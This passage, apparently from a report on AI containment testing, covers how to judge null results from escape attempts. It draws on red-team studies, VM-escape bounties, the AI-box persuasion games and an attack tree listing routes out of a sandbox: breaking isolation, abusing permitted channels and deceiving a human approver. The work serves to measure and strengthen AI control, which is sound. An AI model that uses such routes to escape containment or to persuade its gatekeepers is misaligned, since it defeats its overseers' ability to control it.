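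Lin and colleagues gave ARTEMIS hints, at five levels of detail, about four flaws that people had found and it had missed. It then found each flaw at least once. They conclude that ARTEMIS had trouble recognising the pattern of a flaw rather than exploiting it. ARTEMIS ran on 2025 models, so its exact scores are out of date, but a sponsor can use the same method with people. If testers who failed can succeed after a hint, they originally failed because they didn't notice the flaw, and a better briefing might fix that.

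The 14% may be too low or too high for a containment. A containment is far smaller than 8,000 machines, so a tester can examine each part more thoroughly. The university's testers also had at most ten hours of active work, while a commercial test usually lasts one to two weeks. On the other hand, the IT staff knew about the exercise and let through flagged actions that they would normally block. The instructions also encouraged testers to collect flaws and move on, while someone trying to escape needs only one route but has to follow it all the way out. With ten people on one network, Lin and colleagues had too few results for meaningful statistical tests.

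### When the researchers know the answers

Nobody knows how many flaws a live network has, so nobody can tell what share of them the testers found. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem. According to a later article on HackerNoon, Edmundson and colleagues injected vulnerable code into a web application called Anchor CMS and asked developers to find it. The researchers could then score each reviewer against the list of injected flaws, as with the positive controls for escape attempts.

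According to the HackerNoon article, this experiment and several studies of real code reviews all found that developers can identify certain kinds of security flaw, such as cross-site scripting (where an attacker gets a website to run hostile code in a visitor's browser), but are relatively ineffective overall.

A known list also allows researchers to calculate how many reviewers it takes to find everything. Suppose an application has ten flaws and each reviewer has an independent 50% chance of spotting each one. The probability that k reviewers find all ten is

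(1 − 0.5ᵏ)¹⁰

which first passes 95% at eight reviewers. Now make one of the ten flaws harder, so that only one reviewer in ten notices it. The number of reviewers needed rises to 29, although the average reviewer's score has barely changed. If nobody in the pool can see the flaw, no number is enough. The hardest flaw determines the size of the team, and an average score gives almost no information about the hardest flaw.

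Code review is only partly comparable to an escape attempt. A reviewer only has to find a flaw in the source code, while a tester inside a containment has to exploit it, often in combination with others and without alerting anybody. Reviewers also can't find flaws that aren't in the code they read. The mistaken internet connection that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 was a configuration error, so reviewers would have missed it even if they had understood the isolation software's code perfectly.

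### Hours that count and hours that don't

Sponsors often describe a testing campaign by its length, as in "three weeks without an escape". Intrusion experiments from the 1990s suggest that some hours of testing provide much stronger evidence about security than others.

Researchers at Chalmers University in Sweden invited undergraduates to attack a distributed computer system and recorded their activity continuously. *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) uses data from such experiments to propose that an attack passes through three phases. The companion paper, *Security intrusion process* (1997), calls them the learning, standard attack and innovative attack phases. In the learning phase, attackers are still getting to know the system and are unlikely to breach it.

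How much a null result shows depends on which of the later phases the attackers are in. In the standard phase they apply existing methods. Once those run out they have to invent new ones, which presumably takes longer. For illustration, a tester using standard methods might breach a weak system about once every 10 hours, at a constant rate. The probability of 30 hours without a breach would then be e⁻³, or 5%, so that result would be good evidence that the standard methods do not work. If the same tester has moved on to inventing methods and would succeed about once every 100 hours, the probability of the same 30 hours without a breach is e⁻⁰·³, or 74%, so the result is only weak evidence that the system resists new methods.

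A short campaign by a newcomer may consist mostly of learning and so give the sponsor very little evidence. A tester with the design documents and source code should get through that phase faster, which is another reason to supply them. The Chalmers attackers were students working on an ordinary system of the 1990s, so their breach times are not a good guide to how long a professional would need against a modern sandbox. The phases themselves are a hypothesis about typical behaviour.

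Better evidence exists on how long experts take to exploit a flaw once they have found it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, uses the private records of a group that finds software flaws and writes exploits, programs that take advantage of those flaws. The records cover more than 200 zero-day flaws (flaws with no public fix) from 2002 to 2016. After finding an exploitable flaw, the group's developers took a median of 22 days to produce a fully working exploit. About 71% of the exploits took 31 days or less, and 10% took more than 90.

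If testers inside a containment write exploits at about the group's pace, a three-week campaign could find a real flaw on its first morning and still have an even chance of ending without an escape. The comparison is rough, because the group was building reliable tools for long-term use, while a tester's exploit needs to work only once. Many containment flaws are also configuration mistakes that need no exploit. But when an escape depends on a flaw in the isolation software, the result of a campaign lasting a few weeks may depend as much on how quickly the testers write exploits as on whether such a flaw exists.

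### How often strangers find the same flaw

Lin and colleagues studied ten testers on one network. Records of rediscovery, where someone finds a flaw that another party has already found, offer a larger sample of how much independent searchers' findings overlap. The best-known case is Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. It went unnoticed for about three years until a Google researcher and a Finnish security company found it within days of each other.

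Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how common this is. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined 2,679 records of flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, and counted those that at least two separate parties had reported.

| Software | Flaws | Reported more than once | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chrome (browser) | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Android (phone system) | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
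| Firefox (browser) | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Ablon and Bogart got much lower figures. They asked how much of a private stockpile would be lost if its owner checked it at regular intervals and threw out every flaw that had since become public. The median loss was 5.76% with yearly checks and 0.87% with checks every 90 days. When they treated the whole 14 years as one interval, the loss was 40%.

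Part of the gap comes from who counts as the second finder. Herr and colleagues count any two parties who tell the software's maker, including the maker's own staff and its automated testing tools. Ablon and Bogart compare a private group with the public, and suggest that the two look for different flaws in different ways. Automated testing and manual analysis, for example, often find different flaws. Somebody had also chosen to turn the flaws in Ablon and Bogart's data into working exploits, while some of those in Herr and colleagues' data may not be exploitable at all. Bugcrowd, a firm that runs reward programmes for people who report flaws, gave Herr and colleagues internal figures that are consistent with this. The most severe flaws had a rediscovery rate of 16.9%, against 28.1% and 25.8% for the next two grades.

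The time windows differ too. Once a fix is public, people have little reason to report the flaw again, so Herr and colleagues can see duplicates only between the first report and the fix. For some open-source projects, that period may be as short as a week. Their sample is about 20 times larger than the 127 exploits for which the RAND team had usable dates, and unlike RAND, they published their data.

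Neither study counts rediscoveries that go unreported, such as those by criminals and intelligence agencies, so the true rates of rediscovery are probably higher than both sets of figures. Record-keeping errors can also make the figures too low or too high. OpenSSL's records credit Heartbleed to only one of its two finders. The first version of *Taking Stock* gave rates about three percentage points too high for Chrome and Firefox, partly because automatic tools had filed some of the duplicates and the same person had sometimes filed a report twice.

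The overlap figure that applies to containment depends on who is being compared. Two hired testers with similar training and tools probably resemble the people who report flaws to Google and Mozilla. A hired tester and a real attacker are more like the public and RAND's private group, since the attacker may use other methods and wants only flaws that can be exploited. If their overlap is as low as Ablon and Bogart found, the tester will find few of the flaws the attacker would have used, and fixing what the tester finds will not slow the attacker much.

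Low overlap alone doesn't show how many flaws a system has. Ablon and Bogart point out that flaws could be dense, so that each searcher finds different ones, or very hard to find, or both. As in Anderson's example of a product with a million bugs, a failed escape attempt is decent evidence that a containment isn't full of flaws, but very weak evidence that it has no rare ones. The rediscovery studies can't show how dense flaws are in AI containments, because they cover browsers, phones and general-purpose software with millions of users and large communities of people looking for flaws. Only a handful of people may ever have examined a containment that a company built for its own use.

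### Estimating what nobody found

When testers do find flaws, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many remain. Biologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one team finds 6 weaknesses in a containment, another finds 5, and 3 of these are the same. The second team found 3 of the first team's 6, so it seems to find about half of what is there. Its 5 finds should then be about half of the total:

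6 × 5 / 3 = 10

The two teams have found 6 + 5 − 3 = 8 different weaknesses between them, so about 2 remain unfound.

With numbers this small, the estimate is sensitive to a single decision about whether two reports describe the same weakness. Counting only 2 of the weaknesses as the same would raise it by half, to 15, and counting 4 would cut it by a quarter, to 7.5. Such decisions are a matter of judgement, as the corrections to *Taking Stock* show.

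The method also assumes that every weakness is equally easy to find and that the teams search independently. When some weaknesses are much easier to find than others, both teams find the easy ones, the overlap is large, and the estimate is too low. In the university experiment, applying the formula to all the pairs of testers together gives a total of at most about 41 flaws, fewer than the 49 they had actually found, because the two popular flaws account for most of the overlap between pairs. If teams agree to divide the work between them, they will have few finds in common however few weaknesses there are, and the estimate will be too high.

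A related method looks at how many things have turned up exactly once. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed it while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. If n observations include f₁ kinds of thing that have appeared only once, the Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind is

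f₁ / n

The reasoning is that a search still turning up many things for the first time has probably not seen everything. In the university data, at least 39 flaws had a single finder among 69 entries. The estimate is 39 / 69, so the next valid report from a similar tester would have had a better than even chance of being something new. Ecologists have a formula for the minimum number of species still unseen, which also uses the number that turned up exactly twice. At most 8 of the flaws had exactly two finders, and for ten testers the formula gives

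(9 / 10) × 39² / (2 × 8) ≈ 86

This would mean that the ten professionals had found only slightly more than a third of the flaws that people like them could find. The figure is rough, since the testers may have examined different parts of a very large network, but it makes it unlikely that they had found nearly all of those flaws.

*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the ecologists' approach to fuzzing, which means testing a program automatically with huge numbers of generated inputs. *Assurance in Software Testing* (Böhme, 2018) reports that people who ran fuzzers, like the sponsors of escape attempts, wanted to know what assurance a campaign gives when it exposes no bugs. The method counts the paths that inputs take through the program, which the fuzzer can record even if nothing breaks. If a million inputs have produced 20 paths that occurred exactly once, the next input has about a 1 in 50,000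 chance of taking a new path. The chance that the next input reveals a bug by taking a new path can be no higher than that.

So even though the campaign has found no bugs, there is an upper limit on the residual risk, the probability that the next input reveals one. There are two complications.

Good–Turing assumes that every input comes from the same unchanging source. Many fuzzers break this assumption on purpose. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and tries variations on it, because the surrounding code is a promising place to look. Earlier inputs are then a poor guide to what the search will find next, so the residual risk of such an adaptive campaign can't be estimated directly. Researchers instead use the probability that the next input covers any new code as an upper bound on that risk.

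The other complication is how to estimate that bound. A common shortcut uses the expected number of new pieces of code covered per input, which can count one discovery many times because pieces of code come in groups. One lucky input that opens up a new part of the program may cover 50 new pieces and count 50 times. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) reports a substantial problem with using the Good–Turing estimate this way.

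This method works less well for human testers than for any fuzzer. A person makes a few hundred attempts instead of a few million, and each attempt depends on what they learned from the last one. A Good–Turing estimate from one person's campaign would be close to meaningless. The method makes more sense across several separate campaigns, with each tester's finds as a sample. Even then, it covers only flaws that this kind of tester could find. If ten testers use the same browsers and those browsers won't load a page, none of them will find a flaw behind it, and the estimate of what remains will leave it out.

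### What to write down when nobody gets out

Both methods require some reported flaws. If two teams attack a containment and neither reports anything, the capture–recapture formula becomes 0 × 0 / 0 and the Good–Turing ratio becomes 0 / 0, both of which are undefined. A version of capture–recapture for small samples adds 1 to each count and subtracts 1 from the result. With two empty reports, it gives an estimate of zero flaws, even if neither team did any testing.

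Sponsors can address this problem as Böhme did in fuzzing, by counting events that happen more often than the one that matters. For containment, those events could be partial weaknesses. A tester who never escapes may still find a key with more permissions than it needs, a filter that lets through one kind of traffic it should block, or an alert that fires too late. None of these is an escape, but each could be a step in one. If two teams both fail to get out, and their logs list 6 and 5 partial weaknesses with 3 in common, the sponsor can estimate that about 2 more exist. Nobody knows whether those 2 would complete an escape route, but an estimate of 20 would be a reason to distrust the null result. A report that recorded only "no escape" would not distinguish the two cases.

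Lin and colleagues recorded their testers in unusual detail. Testers were asked to log when they started and stopped, why they were pursuing a target, and each step toward a successful attack. Background software saved screen recordings, every command, and the machine's network connections at two-second intervals. From these records, the researchers could tell whether a tester had never come across a flaw or had seen it and dropped it. One of the strongest testers noticed a directory server early on and noted that it was worth investigating later, but never went back to it, while other testers reported a flaw in that server.

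In a bare list of results, that server looks the same as one the tester had checked and found sound. The old management console that defeated everyone's browser would look the same too. A useful log for an escape attempt therefore needs entries for work that led nowhere:

| Entry in the log | What the sponsor can do with it |
| --- | --- |
| Partial weaknesses, and how the tester found each one | Match them between teams and estimate how many remain |
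| Routes examined, and how thoroughly | Work out what share of the known routes the campaign covered |
| Routes abandoned, with the reason | Treat them as untested and give them to somebody else |
| Leads still open at the end | Extend the campaign, or judge how much more time it needed |
| Tools and methods used on each route | See whether all the teams relied on the same ones |

A sponsor can use such a log to calculate detection power roughly instead of guessing it. Suppose the containment's designers list 40 possible routes out, covering every permitted connection, tool, shared file and person who can approve a request. The tester examines 25 properly, abandons 5 and never reaches the other 10. If a flaw is equally likely to lie on any route, and the tester would catch it 80% of the time on a properly examined route, the campaign's detection power is 25 / 40 × 0.8 = 50%. A careless log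 that counted the abandoned routes as examined would wrongly raise this to 60%. The 80% is still a guess unless it comes from a positive control, but it's a narrower guess than one about the whole campaign.

Separate teams should keep their logs from each other until everyone has finished. If the second team reads the first team's notes, it will probably search more efficiently, but the sponsor can no longer use the overlap between the teams' findings to estimate how many flaws are left. The sponsor has to choose between finding as many flaws as possible and getting that estimate, or pay for enough testers to do both.

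Using different methods is another way to get a meaningful overlap between two sets of findings. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security*, Finifter and Wagner examined nine versions of the same web application both by reading the source code and with an automated tool that attacked the running program from outside. Using both methods on a containment system could reveal a class of flaws that one method misses entirely, which two teams using the same method could not do.

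The calculation with 40 routes depends on the list being complete. A tester may find a forty-first by chance, and a good log should have space to record it, but the 50% doesn't include any route that neither the designers nor the testers have thought of. People who study the design should work on improving the list.

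## Campaigns in which people tried to break out

In 2013 a team of professional penetration testers took over the computers of a military helicopter. Engineers then rebuilt the helicopter's software, and the testers failed when they tried again from a better starting position. DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for both sides under its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. The failure is unusually informative because the same testers had already broken into a weaker version of the target.

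### One helicopter, attacked before and after a rebuild

The helicopter was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, which can fly itself or carry pilots. One onboard computer controls the flight, and another, the mission computer, communicates with the ground station and manages the camera. The researchers tested their methods on a small quadcopter with a similar layout, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the helicopter.

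*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes a threat model in which the attacker works remotely but knows everything about the system, including the design process and all the source code. The threat model excludes physical attacks and assumes correct hardware.

The red team (the group playing the attacker) first spent six weeks testing the unmodified vehicles, with access to their documentation and code, and found serious vulnerabilities in all of them. It compromised the helicopter within an hour and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues attribute the compromise to configuration and memory problems involving third-party components in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune to such attacks.

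For the rebuild, the engineers ran the mission computer's software on seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof that it isolates the programs running on it from one another. They rewrote the most critical software in a language that prevents common memory errors. They left the camera software largely unchanged and ran it in a Linux virtual machine. Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), the builders' final report, explains that this saved effort and gave the red team "jumping off points" for attacks from the inside.

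| Target | Where the red team started | Time allowed | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original helicopter | Outside, with code and documents | Six weeks | Compromised within an hour |
| Original quadcopter | Outside, with code and documents | Six weeks | Taken over in flight |
| Rebuilt quadcopter, first version | Outside, with code and documents | Six weeks | No break-in |
| Both rebuilt aircraft, second version | Outside, with code and documents | Six weeks | No break-in |
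| Both rebuilt aircraft, second version | Administrator of the Linux virtual machine | Within the same six weeks | No break-out |

The last row is the closest to AI containment. The testers could run any program inside the virtual machine with full administrator rights, much as an AI agent might inside a sandbox. They could wreck the camera software, and did so in one test while the quadcopter was flying, but they couldn't get out of the virtual machine or disturb the flight.

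Starting the testers inside also made better use of their time. If they had needed to break in first, they might have spent the six weeks on the outer defences and never tested the barrier between the camera and the rest of the mission computer.

### Why the first attack matters

The red team's earlier successful attack works as a positive control, because it rules out a lack of skill as the reason the team failed against the rebuilt helicopter. The flaws the team exploited in that attack were accidental, so nobody had to choose realistic ones to plant.

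The speed of the first success allows a rough estimate of how much the rebuild achieved. Suppose the testers needed an hour on average to breach the original, and that six weeks amounted to 240 working hours. If the rebuild had raised that average to 80 hours, the chance of no breach in 240 hours would be e⁻³, or about 5%. The testers' failure is good evidence that the helicopter became at least 80 times harder for this team to break into. But if a breach had become 1,000 times harder, the team would still have failed 79% of the time, so six weeks of failure can't reliably distinguish a helicopter like that from one with no way in at all.

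(The estimate is crude. It treats one fast success as an average, assumes a constant rate of success, and counts the team as one person.)

The comparison between the two attacks is an imperfect control. The builders chose what to fix based on the red team's findings, so the testers were probably less able to find the remaining flaws than the first round suggested.

The engineers also changed more than the kernel. According to Rockwell Collins, they split the mission software in two, added one component to authenticate the ground station and another to check which commands each ground station may give, and built in a virtual fence to keep the aircraft inside a permitted area. They added the authentication partly in response to the red team's first assessment. An equally careful rewrite on an ordinary kernel might have produced some of the improvement, but nobody built that version for comparison.

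The more serious gap is that the attack from inside the virtual machine had no baseline for comparison. The original mission software was a single application running on Linux, with no internal barrier to break through. The first attack therefore showed that the team could break into a poorly defended aircraft, but it was little evidence of whether the team could break out of a virtual machine, which takes different skills.

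A demonstration on the quadcopter in April 2017 came closer to providing the missing control. The attackers started inside the camera's virtual machine on two versions of the aircraft. On one version, they used a known hole in the isolation to take over the quadcopter and land it in "hostile territory". The same attack failed on the secure version. Another attack crashed the camera software, but the operator restarted it within seconds and the flight continued. The demonstration confirmed that the attack worked when the hole was there, but it did not measure the attackers' ability to find a hole, because they already knew about this one.

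In the best-known test, in February 2017, the helicopter flew while malicious camera software and an infected USB device attacked the mission computer. A safety pilot could override the autonomous system, and Rockwell Collins says this kept the flight safe whatever happened to the mission software. The risk was therefore smaller than DARPA suggests when it presents the programme as confident enough to risk the lives of two test pilots. The flight was also short and involved only two prepared attacks, so it adds little to the evidence from the six weeks in which testers could try whatever they liked.

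### What the red team still found

DARPA writes that the system has never been successfully hacked, but the red team reports in Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017) that vulnerabilities remained in the final vehicles. The team still credits the builders with "an unprecedented level of security" against many important classes of attack.

Some of the flaws were errors in the specifications. The testers got one of the aircraft to cross its virtual fence, and they found a way to make a ground vehicle hit obstacles because its designers had modelled its braking badly. Other flaws were in the radio communications, much of which the organisers had ruled out of scope early in the programme. In other cases, engineers had misunderstood what a verification tool guaranteed, so they believed they had protection they didn't have.

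These findings are compatible with the failed escape. Cofer and colleagues quote the red team's final assessment of the formally verified components, which found no memory corruption and no breach of the isolation between them. A virtual fence that an aircraft can cross is a different kind of failure. The failed escape supports the claim that an attacker inside the camera's virtual machine could not reach the flight controls. It would be wrong to conclude from it that attackers could not make the vehicles misbehave, because the same red team had evidence that they could.

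Draper Laboratory also mentions that end-of-phase assessments and regular contact between the two sides exposed many additional vulnerabilities, which the builders then removed. The short version of the story, in which the team spends six weeks on the quadcopter and fails to hack it, leaves out these vulnerabilities. An outsider who knew only that result would have had less reason to worry about the next version than the builders did.

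In *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, the builders, Klein, Andronick and colleagues, write that the attack from inside the virtual machine was meant to test how strong their claims were and to "uncover any missed assumptions, interface issues, or other security aspects" they had overlooked. They did not expect it to prove the kernel secure. This is a more sensible description than DARPA's, in which the hackers were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay where they were, because a guarantee that covered the whole system would have left the red team nothing to test.

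The formal verification covered only part of the system. The kernel is about 10,000 lines of code, while the helicopter's original mission software alone had 87,000. The language the engineers used for the rewrite prevents memory errors, but it does not guarantee that a program does the right thing. The networking component was ordinary code. The commercial operating system kept on the flight computer was unverified, as was most of the tool that assembled the final system.

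Even the kernel's proof may not have fully applied to the helicopter. Klein and colleagues describe the proofs as current for certain ARM processors, but the rebuilt mission computer had an Intel chip. The testers' failure to break out was some of the best evidence available for the security of that version of the kernel and all the unverified code around it.

The red team also did some formal analysis. Its members found by hand that an attacker could record a valid message and resend it later, then showed that their model-checking tool could find the same attack. The analysis confirmed an attack they already knew about, but the tool could still be useful because it can repeat the check on every new version of the software, which a person probably won't do.

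### An open invitation at DEF CON

In August 2021 DARPA took the rebuilt quadcopter to DEF CON, a large hacking convention in Las Vegas, and invited anyone there to attack it, but nobody succeeded. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*, this was the first time the agency had opened the system to anyone who wanted to try. Gernot (2021) announced on the seL4 mailing list that the kernel had "predictably" withstood the attacks.

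Neither account reports how many people tried, for how long, or how much they knew about the system beforehand. These details greatly affect how much we can infer from the failures. If an escape route existed and each person independently had a 2% chance of finding it, ten people would all fail 82% of the time, and a hundred would all fail 13% of the time. If we had initially put the probability of a route at 50%, ten failures would lower it only to 45%, while a hundred would lower it to 12%.

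The smaller effect seems more likely. A convention lasts only a few days, so most visitors probably spent their time learning how an unfamiliar aircraft worked. The red team had six weeks with the code and had been studying the aircraft for years. The visitors' attempts also had no control. A video showed a different group breaking into a conventionally built quadcopter, but there is no sign that the people at DEF CON tried this themselves.

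### Thirteen thousand hours and ten flaws

DARPA kept much better records of an earlier public contest, a bug bounty called Finding Exploits to Thwart Tampering (FETT). From July to October 2020, it offered people rewards for reporting flaws in a set of experimental processors. Researchers had designed the processors to block common kinds of attack in hardware, even if the software running on them was faulty.

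According to DARPA's *FETT Bug Bounty Helps Strengthen SSITH Hardware Defenses* (2021), more than 580 security researchers spent over 13,000 hours testing the SSITH processors. They found 10 valid vulnerabilities, seven critical and three high in severity. DARPA concluded that the bounty had proved the designs' value.

The ten flaws came at an average cost of about 1,300 hours each. If they arrived at a steady rate, it's possible to calculate what the organisers would probably have seen had they stopped earlier:

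| Hours of testing | Expected number of flaws found | Chance of finding none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 120 (one person for three weeks) | 0.09 | 91% |
| 500 | 0.4 | 68% |
| 1,300 | 1 | 37% |
| 3,900 | 3 | 5% |
| 13,000 | 10 | 0.005% |

A 500-hour penetration test is large by commercial standards, but it would probably have found no critical flaws in this set of designs, which had at least seven. A 95% chance of finding even one would have required about 5,600 hours. The real chance of finding none early on was probably higher than the table suggests, because most participants would still have been learning how the processors worked.

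The researchers averaged about 22 hours each. If each of the ten flaws had one finder, at most ten researchers found one, and at least 98% found nothing valid. If DARPA had picked 50 of the researchers at random, there would have been at least a 40% chance that the group included none of the successful ones.

(These calculations pool several different processor designs. For any single design, the flaws must have been fewer and a null result even more likely.)

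The rules of the contest also affected the result. DARPA's researchers loaded the processors with software that contained deliberate flaws, which an attacker could have exploited on an ordinary processor. They also challenged participants to write their own faulty programs to defeat the processors' security claims. Most of the bug reports came from this open challenge. If the organisers had only asked people to attack the supplied software, they might have drawn a much more favourable conclusion.

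The supplied software had flaws that were exploitable on unprotected processors, so it worked as a partial control. The low number of reports therefore suggests that the designs blocked many of the attacks they were meant to block. More than half of the critical flaws in the designs came from interactions between the hardware, its firmware (the low-level software built into a device) and the operating system. DARPA took this as a reason to extend verification across those boundaries.

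DARPA's favourable conclusion is consistent with the table. Ten flaws in 13,000 hours may well be an excellent record for experimental hardware. But for a developer who needs containment with no escape route, the same campaign shows that seven critical flaws can survive thousands of hours of skilled attention.

### A quarter of a million dollars for an escape

The HACMS testers had to break out of a virtual machine that ran on a verified kernel. Most cloud virtual machines run on KVM, a part of Linux that has not been formally verified. In June 2024 Google opened kvmCTF, a contest that offered $250,000 to anyone who could break out of a KVM virtual machine and take full control of the host computer.

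In July 2026, Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reported that Google had paid the security researcher Hyunwoo Kim for escaping a virtual machine through a flaw that had been in Linux for about 16 years. The Hacker News (2026) adds that the code Kim published only crashes the host computer, and that the version that takes it over remains private.

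It is unclear whether Google had paid for a full escape before. Kim claimed only that this was the first publicly known escape of its kind that works on both Intel and AMD processors. But the flaw was there when the contest opened, and the public did not learn of it until two years later. Anyone who concluded from the lack of a publicised winner in 2025 that KVM had no escape route would have been wrong.

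It is hard to say how much that silence should have counted, because nobody knows how many people try for an open prize. Google can count the submissions it receives, but not the people who gave up after an afternoon or never looked because they thought they had no chance. Although the size of the prize shows how much Google wanted an escape, it doesn't show how many hours of competent searching the money bought.

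The flaw may have lasted so long because few people had a reason to review the faulty code. In SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that most ordinary installations skip this code. It runs when a customer uses an optional feature that puts one virtual machine inside another, and Krell says it therefore received very little review. Since anyone could have read the code, this looks like a shared blind spot caused by habit.

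A developer can reduce this kind of blind spot without hiring anyone. If an AI system doesn't need to run virtual machines inside virtual machines, switching that feature off should remove the route. Listing every feature the containment leaves on would also let testers see which ones nobody has examined.

#### One person, three escapes

In *Zapscape*, Kim lists three separate KVM escapes under the title "The KVM Escape Trilogy", all with 2026 identification numbers. At least two are in the same neglected area of the code. By Kim's account, one researcher therefore found three escapes in software that much of the computer industry depends on and has strong reason to examine.

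The number of people in a campaign can be a poor measure of how much its failure shows. If only one qualified tester in 200 could find a particular escape route, there is a 90% chance that 20 testers hired at random would all fail. Their failure would lower a 50% belief that the route exists only to 47.5%. A single failed campaign by someone with a 60% chance of finding the route would lower the same 50% belief to 28.6%.

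Skill at finding difficult flaws seems to be concentrated in a few people. At most ten of the more than 580 people in FETT succeeded, and in the university experiment by Lin and colleagues, one of the ten testers made half of the hard finds. These people may also specialise. Someone excellent at breaking into web applications might be no better than average at breaking out of a virtual machine.

Choosing testers by their record is therefore better than hiring more of them, but a record like Kim's isn't enough to estimate detection power. It lists three successes and omits the failed attempts. The successes also involved flaws that Kim chose to look for, in code that Kim knows well. A sponsor who hired Kim to attack an unfamiliar sandbox would still need to run a positive control.

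#### Rewards and what they leave out

Another virtual machine escape followed in October 2026, when the cloud company Vercel ran a $1 million challenge to break its sandbox. The researcher Paulos Yibelo found a serious flaw and received $50,000, the maximum award. Cybernews' *KVM sandbox fail* reports that some people in the industry thought this was far too little, and one engineer suggested the flaw would sell for $1 million on the black market.

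If that is even roughly right, a bounty may have no winner because somebody found a route and sold it elsewhere. Suppose participants have a 60% chance of finding a route if one exists, but only half of those who find it would report it. The campaign then has a 30% chance of revealing an existing route, and a null result lowers a 50% belief that one exists only to 41%. Yibelo also said that many talented hackers don't bother to report what they find. Contracted testers have less opportunity to stay silent, so their null results are easier to interpret.

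PwnEscape, a flaw in Linux versions going back to 4.4, could let an attacker out of a virtual machine. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* located it in the host computer's networking code, outside both KVM and the software that managed the virtual machines, though earlier reports had placed it in KVM. A review limited to the virtual machine software would have missed it.

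How far Yibelo got also depends on the definition of an escape. Clubic's *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* reports that the researchers showed they could read some of the host's memory on Vercel's production systems, but took over a host completely only on their own laboratory machines. iTnews notes that the laboratory setup left out a standard layer of additional confinement, and that Amazon said its own main cloud services were unaffected. Reading the host's memory from inside a sandbox is a containment failure, but a contest that counted only complete takeovers in production might have reported no escapes.

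Clubic reports that Yibelo's team found the flaw in three days using an automated system built partly on an OpenAI model, spending less than $700 on model fees. People chose where to look and checked the results. Counting testers or hours would therefore greatly understate this campaign's strength. Comparing its three days with three days of unaided work by one of the HACMS testers would be equally misleading.

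### Talking a way past the gatekeeper

All of these campaigns attacked technical barriers. If containment also relies on a person who can approve a request or open a connection, an attacker may try to persuade that person instead. The best-known tests of this are the AI-box experiments, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, began in 2002.

AI-box experiments are role-plays between two people. One plays an AI confined to a computer, and the other plays a gatekeeper who can let it out. They talk by text for at least two hours. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper agrees to release the AI, and the gatekeeper can win by refusing until the time is up. The AI player may not offer real money or other real-world rewards for release. Both players agree to keep the conversation secret.

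Yudkowsky, playing the AI, won the first two games, in 2002, against people who had said they could not imagine being persuaded. He later played three more for higher stakes, won the first and lost the other two, and then stopped. Other players have had mixed results. One, who posted on the forum LessWrong as Tuxedage, reported a loss in early 2013 and two wins later that year.

The wins show that a person can talk some gatekeepers into opening the box using only text, but they don't give a reliable success rate. Three wins in five games is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%, and even that range assumes all five gatekeepers were equally hard to persuade. The gatekeepers were volunteers in a game, and letting a fictional AI out had no real consequences. An employee following a written procedure might hold out longer, or might give in sooner because the request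 looks routine and the employee doesn't know it is a test.

A loss is even harder to interpret, because it depends on the particular pair of players. A gatekeeper who resists one person's arguments may still give in to another's. Software testers can at least try the same attack on two systems and compare the results. In these games the attack is a conversation that no one else can read, so nobody can tell whether a losing player tried the most persuasive approach or never thought of it.

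How much a failed attempt shows also depends on the player's skill. Suppose a beginner has a 5% chance of persuading a gatekeeper who is open to persuasion, and an experienced player has a 60% chance. If 20 beginners fail independently, the likelihood ratio is 0.95²⁰, or 0.36. If the experienced player fails once, it is 0.4. Twenty losses by beginners would therefore provide only slightly more evidence than one loss by the experienced player, and hardly any about an attacker more persuasive than everyone who has played.

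Secrecy also prevents the follow-up that made HACMS useful. The helicopter's builders received the red team's findings, fixed the flaws and sent the aircraft back for another attack. An organisation that wants to train its gatekeepers can't learn from Yudkowsky's games which arguments worked. It would have to run its own games, keep the transcripts, and test the same gatekeepers against players who have already persuaded other gatekeepers.

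## What attack trees, threat models and proofs establish, and how they have failed

A tester with a few weeks can try only some of the routes out of a containment system. Analysts instead start from the system's design and try to list every route, then rule each one out. Attack trees and threat models help them list the routes. A formal proof can rule out a whole class of routes at once, provided that the real system matches the one described in the proof.

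### Adding up an attack tree

In an attack tree, alternative steps meet at an OR node and joint steps meet at an AND node. Analysts estimate numbers for the lowest steps and then work upwards:

| What passes upwards | At an AND node | At an OR node |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of success | Multiply the chances | Multiply the chances of failure, then subtract from 1 |
| Cost to the attacker | Add the costs | Take the cheapest branch |

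This small attack tree shows three alternative ways to copy a file out of a sandbox. Each row is one way, and the attacker must complete both of its steps. The numbers are made up.

| Route | Steps | Chance | Hours of work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Break the isolation | Find a flaw in the isolation software (2%) and exploit it (50%) | 1% | 400 + 200 = 600 |
| Use a permitted channel | Find a permitted destination that accepts uploads (30%) and get past the traffic filter (20%) | 6% | 5 + 20 = 25 |
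| Deceive a person | Get a harmful request approved (10%) and avoid an alert (30%) | 3% | 10 + 30 = 40 |

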